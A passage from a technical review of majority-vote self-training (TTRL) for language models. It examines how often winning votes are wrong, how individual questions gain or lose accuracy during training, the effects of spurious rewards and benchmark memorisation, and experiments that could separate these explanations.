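For Qwen2.5-7B, the most common answer was more likely to be correct only at the highest level of agreement, and even there the odds were about even. For Llama-3-8B, agreement made no detectable difference. Bahuguna treats the low figure in Llama's highest-agreement group as a puzzle, but that group has only 35 questions, so the figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way and may be no lower than those of the other groups.

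Althoubi proposes an explanation that Bahuguna could not find, which is that errors cluster when models reason. This cannot be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

Many wrong answers can also have high agreement because most answers do. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, then repeated each question in altered forms such as paraphrases and translations. They scored consistency from 0 to 1, and 60 per cent of the wrong answers scored 0.8 or higher. In 77.7 per cent of those cases, every variant produced the same wrong answer. Their counts imply that only 5.8 per cent of the high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 33.7 per cent of the rest. Keeping only the high-consistency answers would therefore have lowered the error rate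 but retained most of the errors. Because they changed the wording instead of resampling one prompt, their figures measure how stable a model's mistakes are, not the outcome of any particular vote.

Tan and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all match it. They counted these "self-consistent errors" on science and trivia questions, in Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but as many self-consistent errors as smaller models or slightly more. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a detector based on how much the samples differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, since samples that all agree give the detector no differences to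 measure, whether the answer is right or wrong.

In TTRL, a unanimous vote has no effect on the model, so training neither strengthens nor corrects a wrong answer that every sample shares. Training can entrench a wrong answer only when that answer leads the vote without being unanimous.

Voting can correct few answers when a model already gets most questions right. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models five attempts at each question from the American law-school entrance test. On the most recently released test, the six leading models answered 92 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly with a single sample, and Ku found that taking several samples made no meaningful difference.

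Giving more weight to confident samples did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in Althoubi's tests of seven weighting schemes on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. One scheme used each model's token probabilities, another the length of the response, and another a fitted combination of six signals. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, five were, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5 per cent of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 per cent of cases. Even if that advantage is real, it would raise accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point.

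Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. When Qwen2.5-7B writes its final letter, samples that disagree with the winning answer are typically as certain as the rest. On 69 questions held back for this test, these samples favoured their chosen letter over the next best by median odds of at least 700 million to one. Across the whole benchmark, correct samples were slightly more likely than wrong ones to show a large margin, but samples of the same question showed no detectable difference. By the time the model writes the letter, its earlier reasoning has already fixed the choice. Confidence at that token may indicate which questions are easy, but it does not identify which of several conflicting samples to trust.

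### Multiple choice and open answers

On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two wrong samples would match a third of the time even if the model spread its errors evenly. Qwen3-8B's wrong samples matched 77 per cent of the time on GPQA-Diamond in thinking mode, compared with 26 per cent on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement among samples also predicted a correct vote better on AIME in all six of Ding's comparisons, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond. This fits the earlier finding that TTRL gained much more in mathematics than on GPQA-Diamond.

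Lucky guesses also make it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi calculates the limit with a simple model in which a test-taker knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest at random. If a guess is correct with probability c, accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6 per cent on the GPQA-Diamond answers that Althoubi could grade. With c = 0.25, that gives K = 0.18, so about 53 per cent of its correct answers were guesses. Nothing in a model's output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the AUROC of any confidence signal is at most 0.735 here. Agreement reached 0.605, so part of its apparent weakness comes from the test format.

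Errors on open-ended questions are not always scattered, though. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in finance. Their counts imply that 83 per cent of the errors on free-form calculation questions were highly consistent, compared with 60 per cent on one of the multiple-choice exams. Those calculations start from figures in a financial table, and reading a particular wrong row or year would give the same wrong number every time. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because some of the alterations, such as reordering the options, apply only to multiple choice. But they suggest that an open format helps scatter errors only when no single mistake is especially likely.

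### What would settle the question

Most of these rates come from small or older models, on questions whose answers have been public for years. The newest models here, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered only a few versions or samples of each question. Someone deciding whether to use majority-vote self-training today needs modal-hit rates for current leading models, on questions whose answers were established independently of those models and only after they were trained. The answers could come from a new exam, a laboratory measurement or a computer-checked proof.

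Ku's study has part of this design, because its main test appeared after the knowledge cut-off of every model in it. But none of the six leading models missed more than six of the 77 questions on a first attempt, which is too few errors to show where votes fail. A better test would use questions hard enough for the models to get a substantial share wrong. If the modal-hit rate were about 70 per cent, estimating it to within five points would take roughly 320 questions. Each would need at least 64 samples, and more where the top two answers were almost equally common. The researchers would also have to record each wrong answer, not just the number of correct samples, to see whether the errors agree.

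If the most common answer were right about 97 per cent of the time, as with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, self-training would have few errors to entrench, but at about 37 per cent, as with Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA-Diamond, most of the starting labels would be wrong. At rates in between, much would depend on how far the wrong winning answers led the vote. Even a careful test could make the method look better than it is, because the questions people answer first are probably easier than those that remain open.

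## What happens to individual questions during training

Training can change the share of questions whose leading answer is wrong, but most papers report only average accuracy, which doesn't show how that share changes. Average accuracy often rises a lot. In *CoRE*, Mehrish (2026) ran TTRL three times on each of 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose by 20.4 points on average. Some of that gain may come from questions that the model used to get wrong, and some from questions that it usually got right and now gets right more reliably. Accuracy may also have fallen on some questions, which the average wouldn't show.

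These effects combine in an invented benchmark of ten questions:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Effect on pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | +12 points |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | +16 points |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −15 points |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Pass@1 rises from 50 to 63 per cent, even though the model now nearly always fails three questions that it used to get right more often than not. The majority vote becomes less accurate, with the right answer leading on six questions after training, down from seven before. The count of seven assumes that a single wrong answer dominates on the two questions that start at 0.20.

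### Sorting questions by outcome

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, by Hongxiang Lin and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, looks for such hidden losses. They ran TTRL on three models with 64 samples per vote, and sorted the questions by their accuracy near the start and end of training. Across MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5 per cent of the questions were right throughout, 0.7 per cent were classed as "learned", and 21.6 per cent as "degraded". They conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model already had, and that questions going from right to wrong outnumber the learned ones by 31 to 1.

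The results for individual models and benchmarks vary widely (in per cent of questions):

| Model | Benchmark | Right throughout | Learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AMC | 24.1 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 63.0 | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AMC | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
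| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 74.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The overall percentages match pooling 1,590 results, from three models on 530 questions each. That makes about 343 degraded results and 11 learned ones. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of the degraded results. Without that run, the ratio of degraded to learned results falls from 31 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Qwen3-4B seems to have more learned questions than degraded ones, since subtracting the other models' results leaves about seven learned and four degraded.

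Lin and colleagues suggest that damage is worst on questions of medium difficulty, where a model can produce plausible wrong answers that attract a majority. They argue that false agreement rarely forms on questions far beyond the model's ability, though it did form in the AIME 2025 run by Wang and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also count a question as degraded only if the model initially got it right at least half the time, so a benchmark far beyond the model's ability can't show much degradation, regardless of how the votes turn out.

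### What the categories measure

The appendix defines six categories. In their definitions, a is a question's average accuracy over the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and b is its average accuracy over the last five.

| Category | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | a ≥ 0.7 | b ≥ 0.6 |
| Degraded | a ≥ 0.5 | b < a − 0.2 |
| Learned | a < 0.15 | b ≥ 0.5 |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 ≤ a < 0.7 | b < a − 0.15 |
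| Marginal stable | 0.15 ≤ a < 0.7 | b ≥ a − 0.15 |
| Always wrong | a < 0.15 | b < 0.5 |

Lin and colleagues describe the degraded questions in one place as having lost accuracy and in another as having gone from correct to incorrect, but their definition requires only a loss of accuracy. A question that falls from 0.75 to 0.50 counts as degraded, although the right answer could still win nearly every vote if the wrong answers are scattered. The categories also overlap, because a question that falls from 0.90 to 0.65 counts as both "right throughout" and "degraded".

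A question can count as "degraded" after falling just over 20 points, but to count as "learned" it must rise more than 35 points from a very low start. In the invented benchmark, three questions would count as degraded and none as learned. The two that rose from 0.20 to 1.00 would be "marginal stable", a category Lin and colleagues describe as showing no significant change.

On MATH-500, however, these definitions probably have little effect on the ratio. The degraded questions lost an average of 63 points with Llama and 57 with Qwen2.5-7B, so their average final accuracy was at most 0.37 and 0.43, respectively. Most of them probably went from right to wrong. The "marginal stable" category can contain at most two improved questions per run, because the other five categories account for 498 of the 500. Even if both questions improved greatly, Llama's count would be 269 degraded to 3 learned.

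A bigger problem is that the category figures conflict with the same paper's accuracy figures. Multiplying each category's average change by its share of the questions, then adding the results, gives the change over the whole benchmark. For Llama on MATH-500, this implies a fall of about 36 points, yet the paper reports a rise in pass@1 from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the categories imply a fall of 9 points, while reported accuracy rose from 77.2 to 81.0 per cent. Hidden losses on individual questions cannot explain the discrepancy, because average accuracy includes them. The accuracy table may give the best point of each run while the categories describe the end, or answers may have been graded differently for the two measurements.

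Average accuracy on questions that were right throughout training fell by 4 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen2.5-7B. It should have risen if the gains came from sharpening, meaning that training mainly made right answers more reliable.

Part of the reason may be that "initial" accuracy already includes some training. Qwen3-4B was right throughout on 74.4 per cent of MATH-500, which requires an initial accuracy of at least 0.7 on each of those questions. Those questions alone would contribute at least 52 points to the benchmark average, but the untrained model scored only 52.9 per cent in total, leaving less than one point for the rest. More likely, the model had already improved by the first few checkpoints. Its accuracy rose to 89.1 per cent, and any early part of that gain would not show up as learning. Some of the gain may reflect learning to finish responses within 3,072 tokens, the limit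 that Zuo and colleagues also used.

### The flip rate and the closing window

Lin and colleagues also track how often the winning answer changes, which doesn't require an answer key. A question's flip rate is the share of recent steps (the last five by default) at which its pseudo-label changed from the previous step. A benchmark's flip rate is the share of its questions whose pseudo-label changed between consecutive steps.

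In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate peaked early and then fell as the samples came to agree. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1 per cent of samples on the questions under study were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3 per cent were correct after it fell. On questions that ended up degraded or always wrong, the right answer won about 58 per cent of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third of training. They call the early period, when the right answer can still win some votes, the "correct-answer extinction window". It lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME.

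A falling flip rate shows that the vote is settling, but not whether it is settling on the right answer. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the right one 0.35, the right answer wins about 32 per cent of 64-sample votes. If the model did not change, two consecutive votes would disagree about 44 per cent of the time (2 × 0.32 × 0.68). After one round of the simplified update, they would almost never disagree. The flip rate would also fall if the leading answer were the right one.

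Lin and colleagues treat a wrong answer as locked in once it has more than half of the samples, which is sometimes too early. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.50 and the right one 0.45, the right one still wins about a third of 64-sample votes. Hwang and colleagues' threshold of 95 per cent is a safer sign of lock-in, because they saw no reversals above it. Lin and colleagues report that the model rarely became reliably right again on degraded questions, but they don't give a rate.

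### Old answers and new ones

Wang and colleagues recorded which AMC questions Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's first majority vote got right, then checked which questions the model solved throughout training. The model gradually came to solve most, but not all, of the questions the vote had got right, and occasionally solved one the vote had got wrong. Training therefore mainly taught the model to give the vote's correct answers in its individual responses, as the sharpening view predicts, but the first vote did not strictly limit which questions the model could solve.

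Wang and colleagues repeated the tracking on MATH-500. The same model recovered nearly all of the questions that its first vote had solved, and Llama-3.2-3B recovered about 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues, using Llama-3.2-3B on the same benchmark, found that 53.8 per cent of questions degraded and 2.8 per cent stayed right throughout. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they tracked TTRL or their own method, which replays earlier unanimous answers to prevent forgetting. But they report that ordinary TTRL raised Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.3 to 57.4 per cent at the last checkpoint, which is hard to reconcile with severe losses on more than half of the questions. The Llama result that dominates the 31-to-1 ratio may therefore reflect Lin and colleagues' setup more than TTRL in general.

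To isolate the effect of training on a single question, He et al. picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 passes, with eight samples per pass. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training made the model more confident in it.

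This experiment rewarded each response with the average log-probability of its tokens instead of using votes. This reward favours low-entropy output, so a confident response could earn the most even if few samples shared its answer. On the two problems that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right even though the greedy response was wrong. A greedy response can differ from the most common sampled answer, so the model's most common answer may not have changed on either problem. With only 25 problems, the true rate of change could plausibly be between about 3 and 31 per cent.

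New right answers seem to be more common when a model trains on many problems together. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports corrected answers on 13 of 66 problems where the initial majority was wrong. As a control, the paper measured how often the most common answer differed between two independent halves of the samples. The correction rate was about three times as high, so chance would explain about four of the 13. The model did not train on these problems, so the other corrections must have come from what it learned on other problems. Training still changed the answers of single samples more than it changed the vote.

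The largest sign of new answers is still that the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its own starting vote by 17 points. If the benchmark was AMC, that is about 14 of 83 questions. But Lin and colleagues found no learned questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC. Unlike that model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no instruction tuning, so it may have had more to gain from learning to finish its responses properly.

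### Losses with an answer key

Models stop reliably answering some questions they used to get right even when they train on true answers, so wrong votes cannot cause every loss. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on problems with images and called a question "mastered" when every sampled answer was right. In 269 of 1,275 later checks of mastered questions (21 per cent), the model gave both right and wrong answers. They attribute these losses to training updates on other questions.

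Some of the 21 per cent is probably due to chance. With their default of eight samples per check, a question whose accuracy stayed at 0.97 would produce at least one wrong sample 22 per cent of the time. Their controlled comparison is better evidence of forgetting. They reviewed the same mastered questions either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. Retention was lower with delayed review, and the gap widened as the delay grew.

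Other studies that train with true answers also find that the model improves on some questions and gets worse on others. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 samples per MATH-500 question and found that training helped the easier questions at the expense of the hardest. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that the model became able to solve some questions it had failed in all 256 samples, but lost the ability to solve others. Some of the new solutions had also disappeared by the twentieth pass through the data. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how training can push success rates toward 0 or 1, which raises pass@1 but lowers coverage.

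To measure how much further damage wrong votes do, researchers would need to compare majority-vote training with training on the true answers to the same questions. Lin and colleagues' categories do not include that comparison.

### Counting gains and losses the same way

*KARL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions that require search, reports changes in a better format. It groups questions by whether the model solved them in all, some or none of 16 attempts, and gives the share that moved from each group to another. Of the questions partly solved at the start, 33.3 per cent became fully solved, and 37.2 per cent of the unsolved ones became partly solved. Of the fully solved questions, 6.4 per cent became partly solved and none became unsolved.

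Even in this format, a question can appear to go from unsolved to solved by chance. If a model's true accuracy on an unsolved question stays at 3 per cent, a new set of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 39 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore measure the untrained model twice and count only changes after training that exceed those between the two measurements.

For majority-vote training, both measurements should come before the first update, so that the baseline doesn't include early gains. They should record each question's accuracy and most common answer, and count wrong answers separately from responses that never reached an answer. With 64 samples per measurement, a question whose accuracy stays at 0.5 will appear to lose more than 20 percentage points in about one of every 80 comparisons, so 256 samples would be safer. Training a second copy of the model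 on the same questions with true answers would show which losses are specific to voting.

The hopeful view would gain support if the most common answer changed from wrong to right on many questions, even among those where the untrained model had already finished its responses. If nearly all the improvement came on questions where the right answer was already the most common, the sharpening view would better explain the gains.

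## Whether training on wrong votes can still improve a model

Condorcet's theorem treats each question separately, but training on one question can change a language model's answers to others. In principle, a model might therefore improve even when it trains on wrong votes.

Most individual rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. Zuo and colleagues give this as another reason for optimism, but it helps the model much less than they suggest.

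### Correct rewards from a wrong label

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's samples give the winning wrong answer, 10 per cent give the right answer, and the other 70 per cent give various other wrong answers. That 70 per cent earns 0, exactly as it would under the true answer. Mistaken rewards go only to the samples that match the wrong winner, which earn 1, and to the right samples, which earn 0. If w is the winner's share and c is the right answer's share, then whenever the label is wrong

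reward accuracy = 1 − w − c

Zuo and colleagues call a reward of 0 that is correct despite a wrong label a "lucky hit", and they use lucky hits to explain why TTRL worked on AIME 2024. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 37 per cent of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. The formula implies that, on the questions with wrong labels, the winning answer and the right answer together made up about 13 per cent of the samples. The model's answers were indeed scattered, and the most common one accounted for only 16.6 per cent of the samples.

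*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between vote accuracy and reward accuracy for a method that does not change the model's weights. The system finds unlabelled questions similar to the target question, has the model attempt each one eight times, and tells the model which attempts matched the majority vote. The model comments on each attempt, and the exchange becomes part of the prompt for the target question. On AIME 2024, 16.56 per cent of the votes and 71.71 per cent of the rewards were correct. On AIME 2025, the figures were 20.00 and 73.33 per cent.

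Such figures look high only because most answers to hard questions are wrong, so 0 is usually the correct reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an accuracy of 12.9 per cent on AIME 2024. If every sample had earned 0, about 87 per cent of the rewards would have been correct, only slightly below TTRL's 92 per cent, but the model would have learned nothing, as with a unanimous vote. The model in *TR-ICRL* started at 7.9 per cent, so giving every sample 0 would have been correct about 92 per cent of the time, far more often than the actual rewards were.

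The correct zeros do not help the model learn the right answer to the question itself. In the example, the average reward is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so GRPO gives each response that matches the wrong winner an advantage of +2 and every other response −0.5, including the right ones. Under the true label, the right responses would have had an advantage of +3. Training does make many wrong answers less likely, but the only answer it rewards is also wrong. He and colleagues get this backwards in their appendix, where their example of a lucky hit is a correct response that earns 0, which is an error under their own formula.

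Reward accuracy also falls as the wrong answer that wins the vote becomes more common. Under the simplified update from earlier, with β = 1, that answer's share rises from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.65 and 0.83 over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Reward accuracy drops from 70 per cent to 52, 31 and 15 per cent. High reward accuracy at the start of training mostly shows that the model has not yet settled on an answer.

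### Learning that carries over

Training on wrong votes can improve a model only if what it learns is useful on other questions. This is plausible, because a response with a wrong final answer may still set the problem up sensibly, get most of the steps right and state its answer clearly. Rewarding the response strengthens all of these along with the mistake. Penalising the other responses may also help. If many of them repeated themselves or ran out of tokens, training makes those failures rarer across all questions.

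He et al. looked for this effect by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six MATH-500 problems. As in their 25-problem experiment, they based the reward on the model's confidence, not a vote. On all six problems, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Even so, the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right during training.

However, those two test problems were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model was probably already close to solving them, so almost any training that increased its confidence might have been enough. The experiment shows that training on wrong answers to one problem can correct the model's answer to another, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

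In their other experiment, He and colleagues did use votes. They drew 64 samples for each problem in DAPO, kept the problems on which a wrong answer won with more than 40 per cent of the samples, and trained the same model on 32 of those problems. A few early steps produced one or two correct votes, and after 100 steps there were none. The samples increasingly agreed on the wrong answers, as the sharpening view predicts. Yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose, and the model did not collapse.

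The small number of problems probably matters. After 600 updates on 32 DAPO problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. He and colleagues infer that training on a small set overfits to those problems without changing the model's general behaviour. This may explain why the errors did not spread, but a purely local change cannot explain the gains on other competitions, so something more general must have changed as well. Perhaps the model learned useful habits before its samples became nearly unanimous and training stopped changing it.

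These gains appear only as curves on a graph, for one small model. The experiment also lacks a control run with random rewards on the same 32 problems, so it doesn't show whether the content of the votes contributed to the gains.

Gains also carry over to other problems when some of the votes are right. Training on AMC's 40 problems also improved He and colleagues' model on AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time, tested it on the others and found substantial gains on all of them. They conclude that TTRL doesn't rely on overfitting. The result is good evidence that training changed something general, but they tried this with only one model, and it doesn't separate the effect of the wrong votes from that of the right ones.

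### Rewards without information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the kind of controls that He and colleagues' experiment lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a separate set of problems on which it scored 49.4 per cent before training. For the majority-vote labels, they drew 64 samples per problem from the original model and fixed the labels before training. For the deliberately wrong labels, they kept only the problems on which the majority vote was wrong.

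| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the vote | 27.1 |
| Matching the vote, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of responses) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training on only the wrong votes produced almost as large a gain as training on all the votes. The comparison isn't exact, because the wrong votes came from a smaller and probably harder set of problems. Still, very little of the improvement seems to have depended on the votes being right. Rewards with no information about the answer also raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by more than 20 points, so the model's large gain from TTRL on that test is weak evidence for the jury theorem.

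Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a side effect of clipping, the GRPO rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent either way, a token at 0.50 can move between 0.40 and 0.60. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping limits only its decreases. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, but this asymmetry makes the most likely tokens even more likely over time. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output.

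This is also sharpening, but of habits of reasoning rather than final answers, and its effect depends on the habits. Before training, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 included Python code, although the model could not run it. Those responses were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.0 per cent for the rest. Training with any of the weak or meaningless rewards raised the share with code to about 90 per cent or more. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without training by making each response begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

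Code use does not fully explain why training on wrong votes helped. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding answers that matched wrong votes still helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on harder tests. They suggest that many wrong labels are close to the true value, so rewarding matches still reinforces mostly correct reasoning. They also note that a response can match a label only if it states an answer that the program can read.

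Part of the remaining gain probably comes from models learning to finish their responses properly instead of repeating themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found repetition in up to about 40 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to MATH-500 and 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, but in only about 2 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's. Almost any reward that favours properly finished responses can improve a model that repeats itself. The same paper found that fixing the format accounts for much, but not all, of the gain from training on one correctly labelled example.

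Grading can make such changes look like better reasoning. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair consisting of an original model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on true answers. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82 per cent of the reported gain came from the trained models putting their answers in the box where grading programs look first. The original models had often stated the same answers in ordinary text. This probably matters less for TTRL's gains in mathematics, because on MATH-500 and GSM8K the original and trained models both boxed 96 to 97 per cent of the answers that Lyu's program could read.

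### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated their experiments on eight more models. Wrong votes improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models too, but rewards of this kind almost never improved Llama or OLMo models. This suggests that wrong votes don't teach models about mathematics in general, since that should help other families as well. TTRL itself produced little or no gain on most of the models outside the Qwen family.

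Zuo and colleagues responded by testing TTRL on more models, with better results. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9 to 61.6 per cent and Mistral-Nemo from 40.8 to 51.0. On AIME 2024, a Llama model that had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent. The two groups used different settings, which may be why they disagree. Zuo and colleagues' results suggest that majority-vote training can help models other than Qwen, but many of those votes were right, and the evidence that wrong votes help still comes mainly from Qwen models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative or wrong rewards also helped a Llama model, but on only two of the study's tasks.

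### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's models improved instead because they had seen the test questions before. They gave each model the first 60 per cent of a problem's text and checked whether it could reproduce the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
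| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Given the same fragments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems. It could hardly have worked out so many answers without seeing the whole questions. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models.

A memorised answer is well suited to carry-over, because the model already has it and may need only a little more confidence, or a tidier response, to produce it. This weakens several of the results above. The two corrected problems reported by He and colleagues came from MATH-500, and they measured the gains from wrong votes on AMC and AIME 2024. Even the best evidence that TTRL creates new right answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 17-point lead over its own starting vote, probably comes from AMC.

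Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, fit this explanation. Rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer.

Wu and colleagues then tested wrong votes on questions that no model could have memorised. They generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, trained on 700 of each length and held back 300. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 samples from the original model. With wrong votes, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended below its starting greedy score when trained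 with wrong or random rewards.

They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on older benchmarks, but their test has two weaknesses. First, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, so an answer off by 0.1 on a true value of 8,586 earned about 0.95. By their description, the wrong-vote reward was all or nothing, and exact matches must be rare when answers run to ten decimal places. The wrong votes may therefore have failed partly because they rewarded so few responses. Second, a response with a wrong final answer is most likely to help by teaching the model to choose a better method, and long arithmetic leaves little room for that.

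*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with evidence from inside the models, but it classifies questions that changed from wrong to right as leaked, so it cannot tell a memorised answer from a newly reasoned one. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the gains come from clipping, contamination or the general strength of the model. These explanations are compatible, since clipping could well lead a model to produce an answer it had memorised. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* says that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

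### When a learner can outperform its labels

A model can learn more than its labels contain under the right conditions. Colin Wei and colleagues proved this for self-training in 2020, in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Their setting is classification, such as sorting photographs into cats and dogs. Two examples are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or shifting the colours, can turn them into nearly the same picture. The proof rests on three main conditions:

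- Neighbours almost always belong to the same class.
- Any small group of examples from a class has a much larger group of neighbours, at least c times its size, where c is greater than 3. Wei and colleagues call this expansion.
- The pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of each class.

Training then fits the pseudo-labels while penalising the model for labelling neighbours differently. Because of expansion, the mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, so the model cannot reproduce all the wrong labels without giving some neighbours different labels. If neighbours never cross between classes, the trained model's error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the error of the pseudo-labels. If 20 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong, c can be at most 5 in this bound, and c = 5 would guarantee an error of no more than 10 per cent.

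Majority-vote training on maths problems does not meet these conditions. Its objective does not penalise treating similar questions differently. Two similar problems usually have different answers, so they are not neighbours in the required sense. Rewordings of one problem share an answer, but in the finance experiments described earlier, a model often repeated its mistake when the wording changed, so most of a wrong label's neighbours may also be wrong. The labels are also often too inaccurate. At the start of TTRL on AIME 2024, 63 per cent were wrong.

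A looser version of the idea is more promising. If many problems call for the same method and the vote is right on most of them, a model could learn the method from those problems and correct its answers to the rest. This would be a good reason to expect training on a mixture of right and wrong votes to help, though Wei's theorem does not prove it. This argument can't explain the experiments in which nearly every vote was wrong, because those runs had almost no correct labels to outweigh the errors. Their gains must have come from abilities or memories the model already had, from better-finished responses, or from sound steps on the way to wrong answers, and only in the last case would the model have learned mathematics from a wrong vote.

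### An experiment to separate the explanations

Wu and colleagues' study has most of what a test of this question needs, including wrong votes, new questions and two families of models. A more decisive version would use problems that require a choice of method and were written after every model's training data ended. It would also include at least one family that shows little sign of memorisation. Before the experiment, researchers would give each model some training in finishing its responses and boxing its answers, so that nobody could mistake those improvements for better mathematics.

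The researchers would then find the training problems on which a large vote is wrong and train four copies of each model on them. One copy would get rewards for matching the wrong vote, one for matching the true answer, one for giving any boxed answer, and one at random. To keep the comparison fair, the random rewards should be as frequent as the wrong-vote rewards, and all copies should train on the same problems for the same number of updates. They would test the copies on new problems, with enough samples on each to show whether the most common answer had changed.

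If the copy trained on wrong votes clearly beat the copies trained on boxed answers and random rewards across several model families, its gains would have to come from the content of the wrong responses. If all three improved equally, the votes would have contributed nothing. Improvement only on older benchmarks would suggest memorisation.

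## What can be corrected without an outside check

Researchers who study wrong votes use an answer key to find them. People who use majority-vote self-training usually have no key, so they must correct wrong votes using the model's own outputs or a check that is easier to obtain than a key.

### Why votes cannot reveal their own errors
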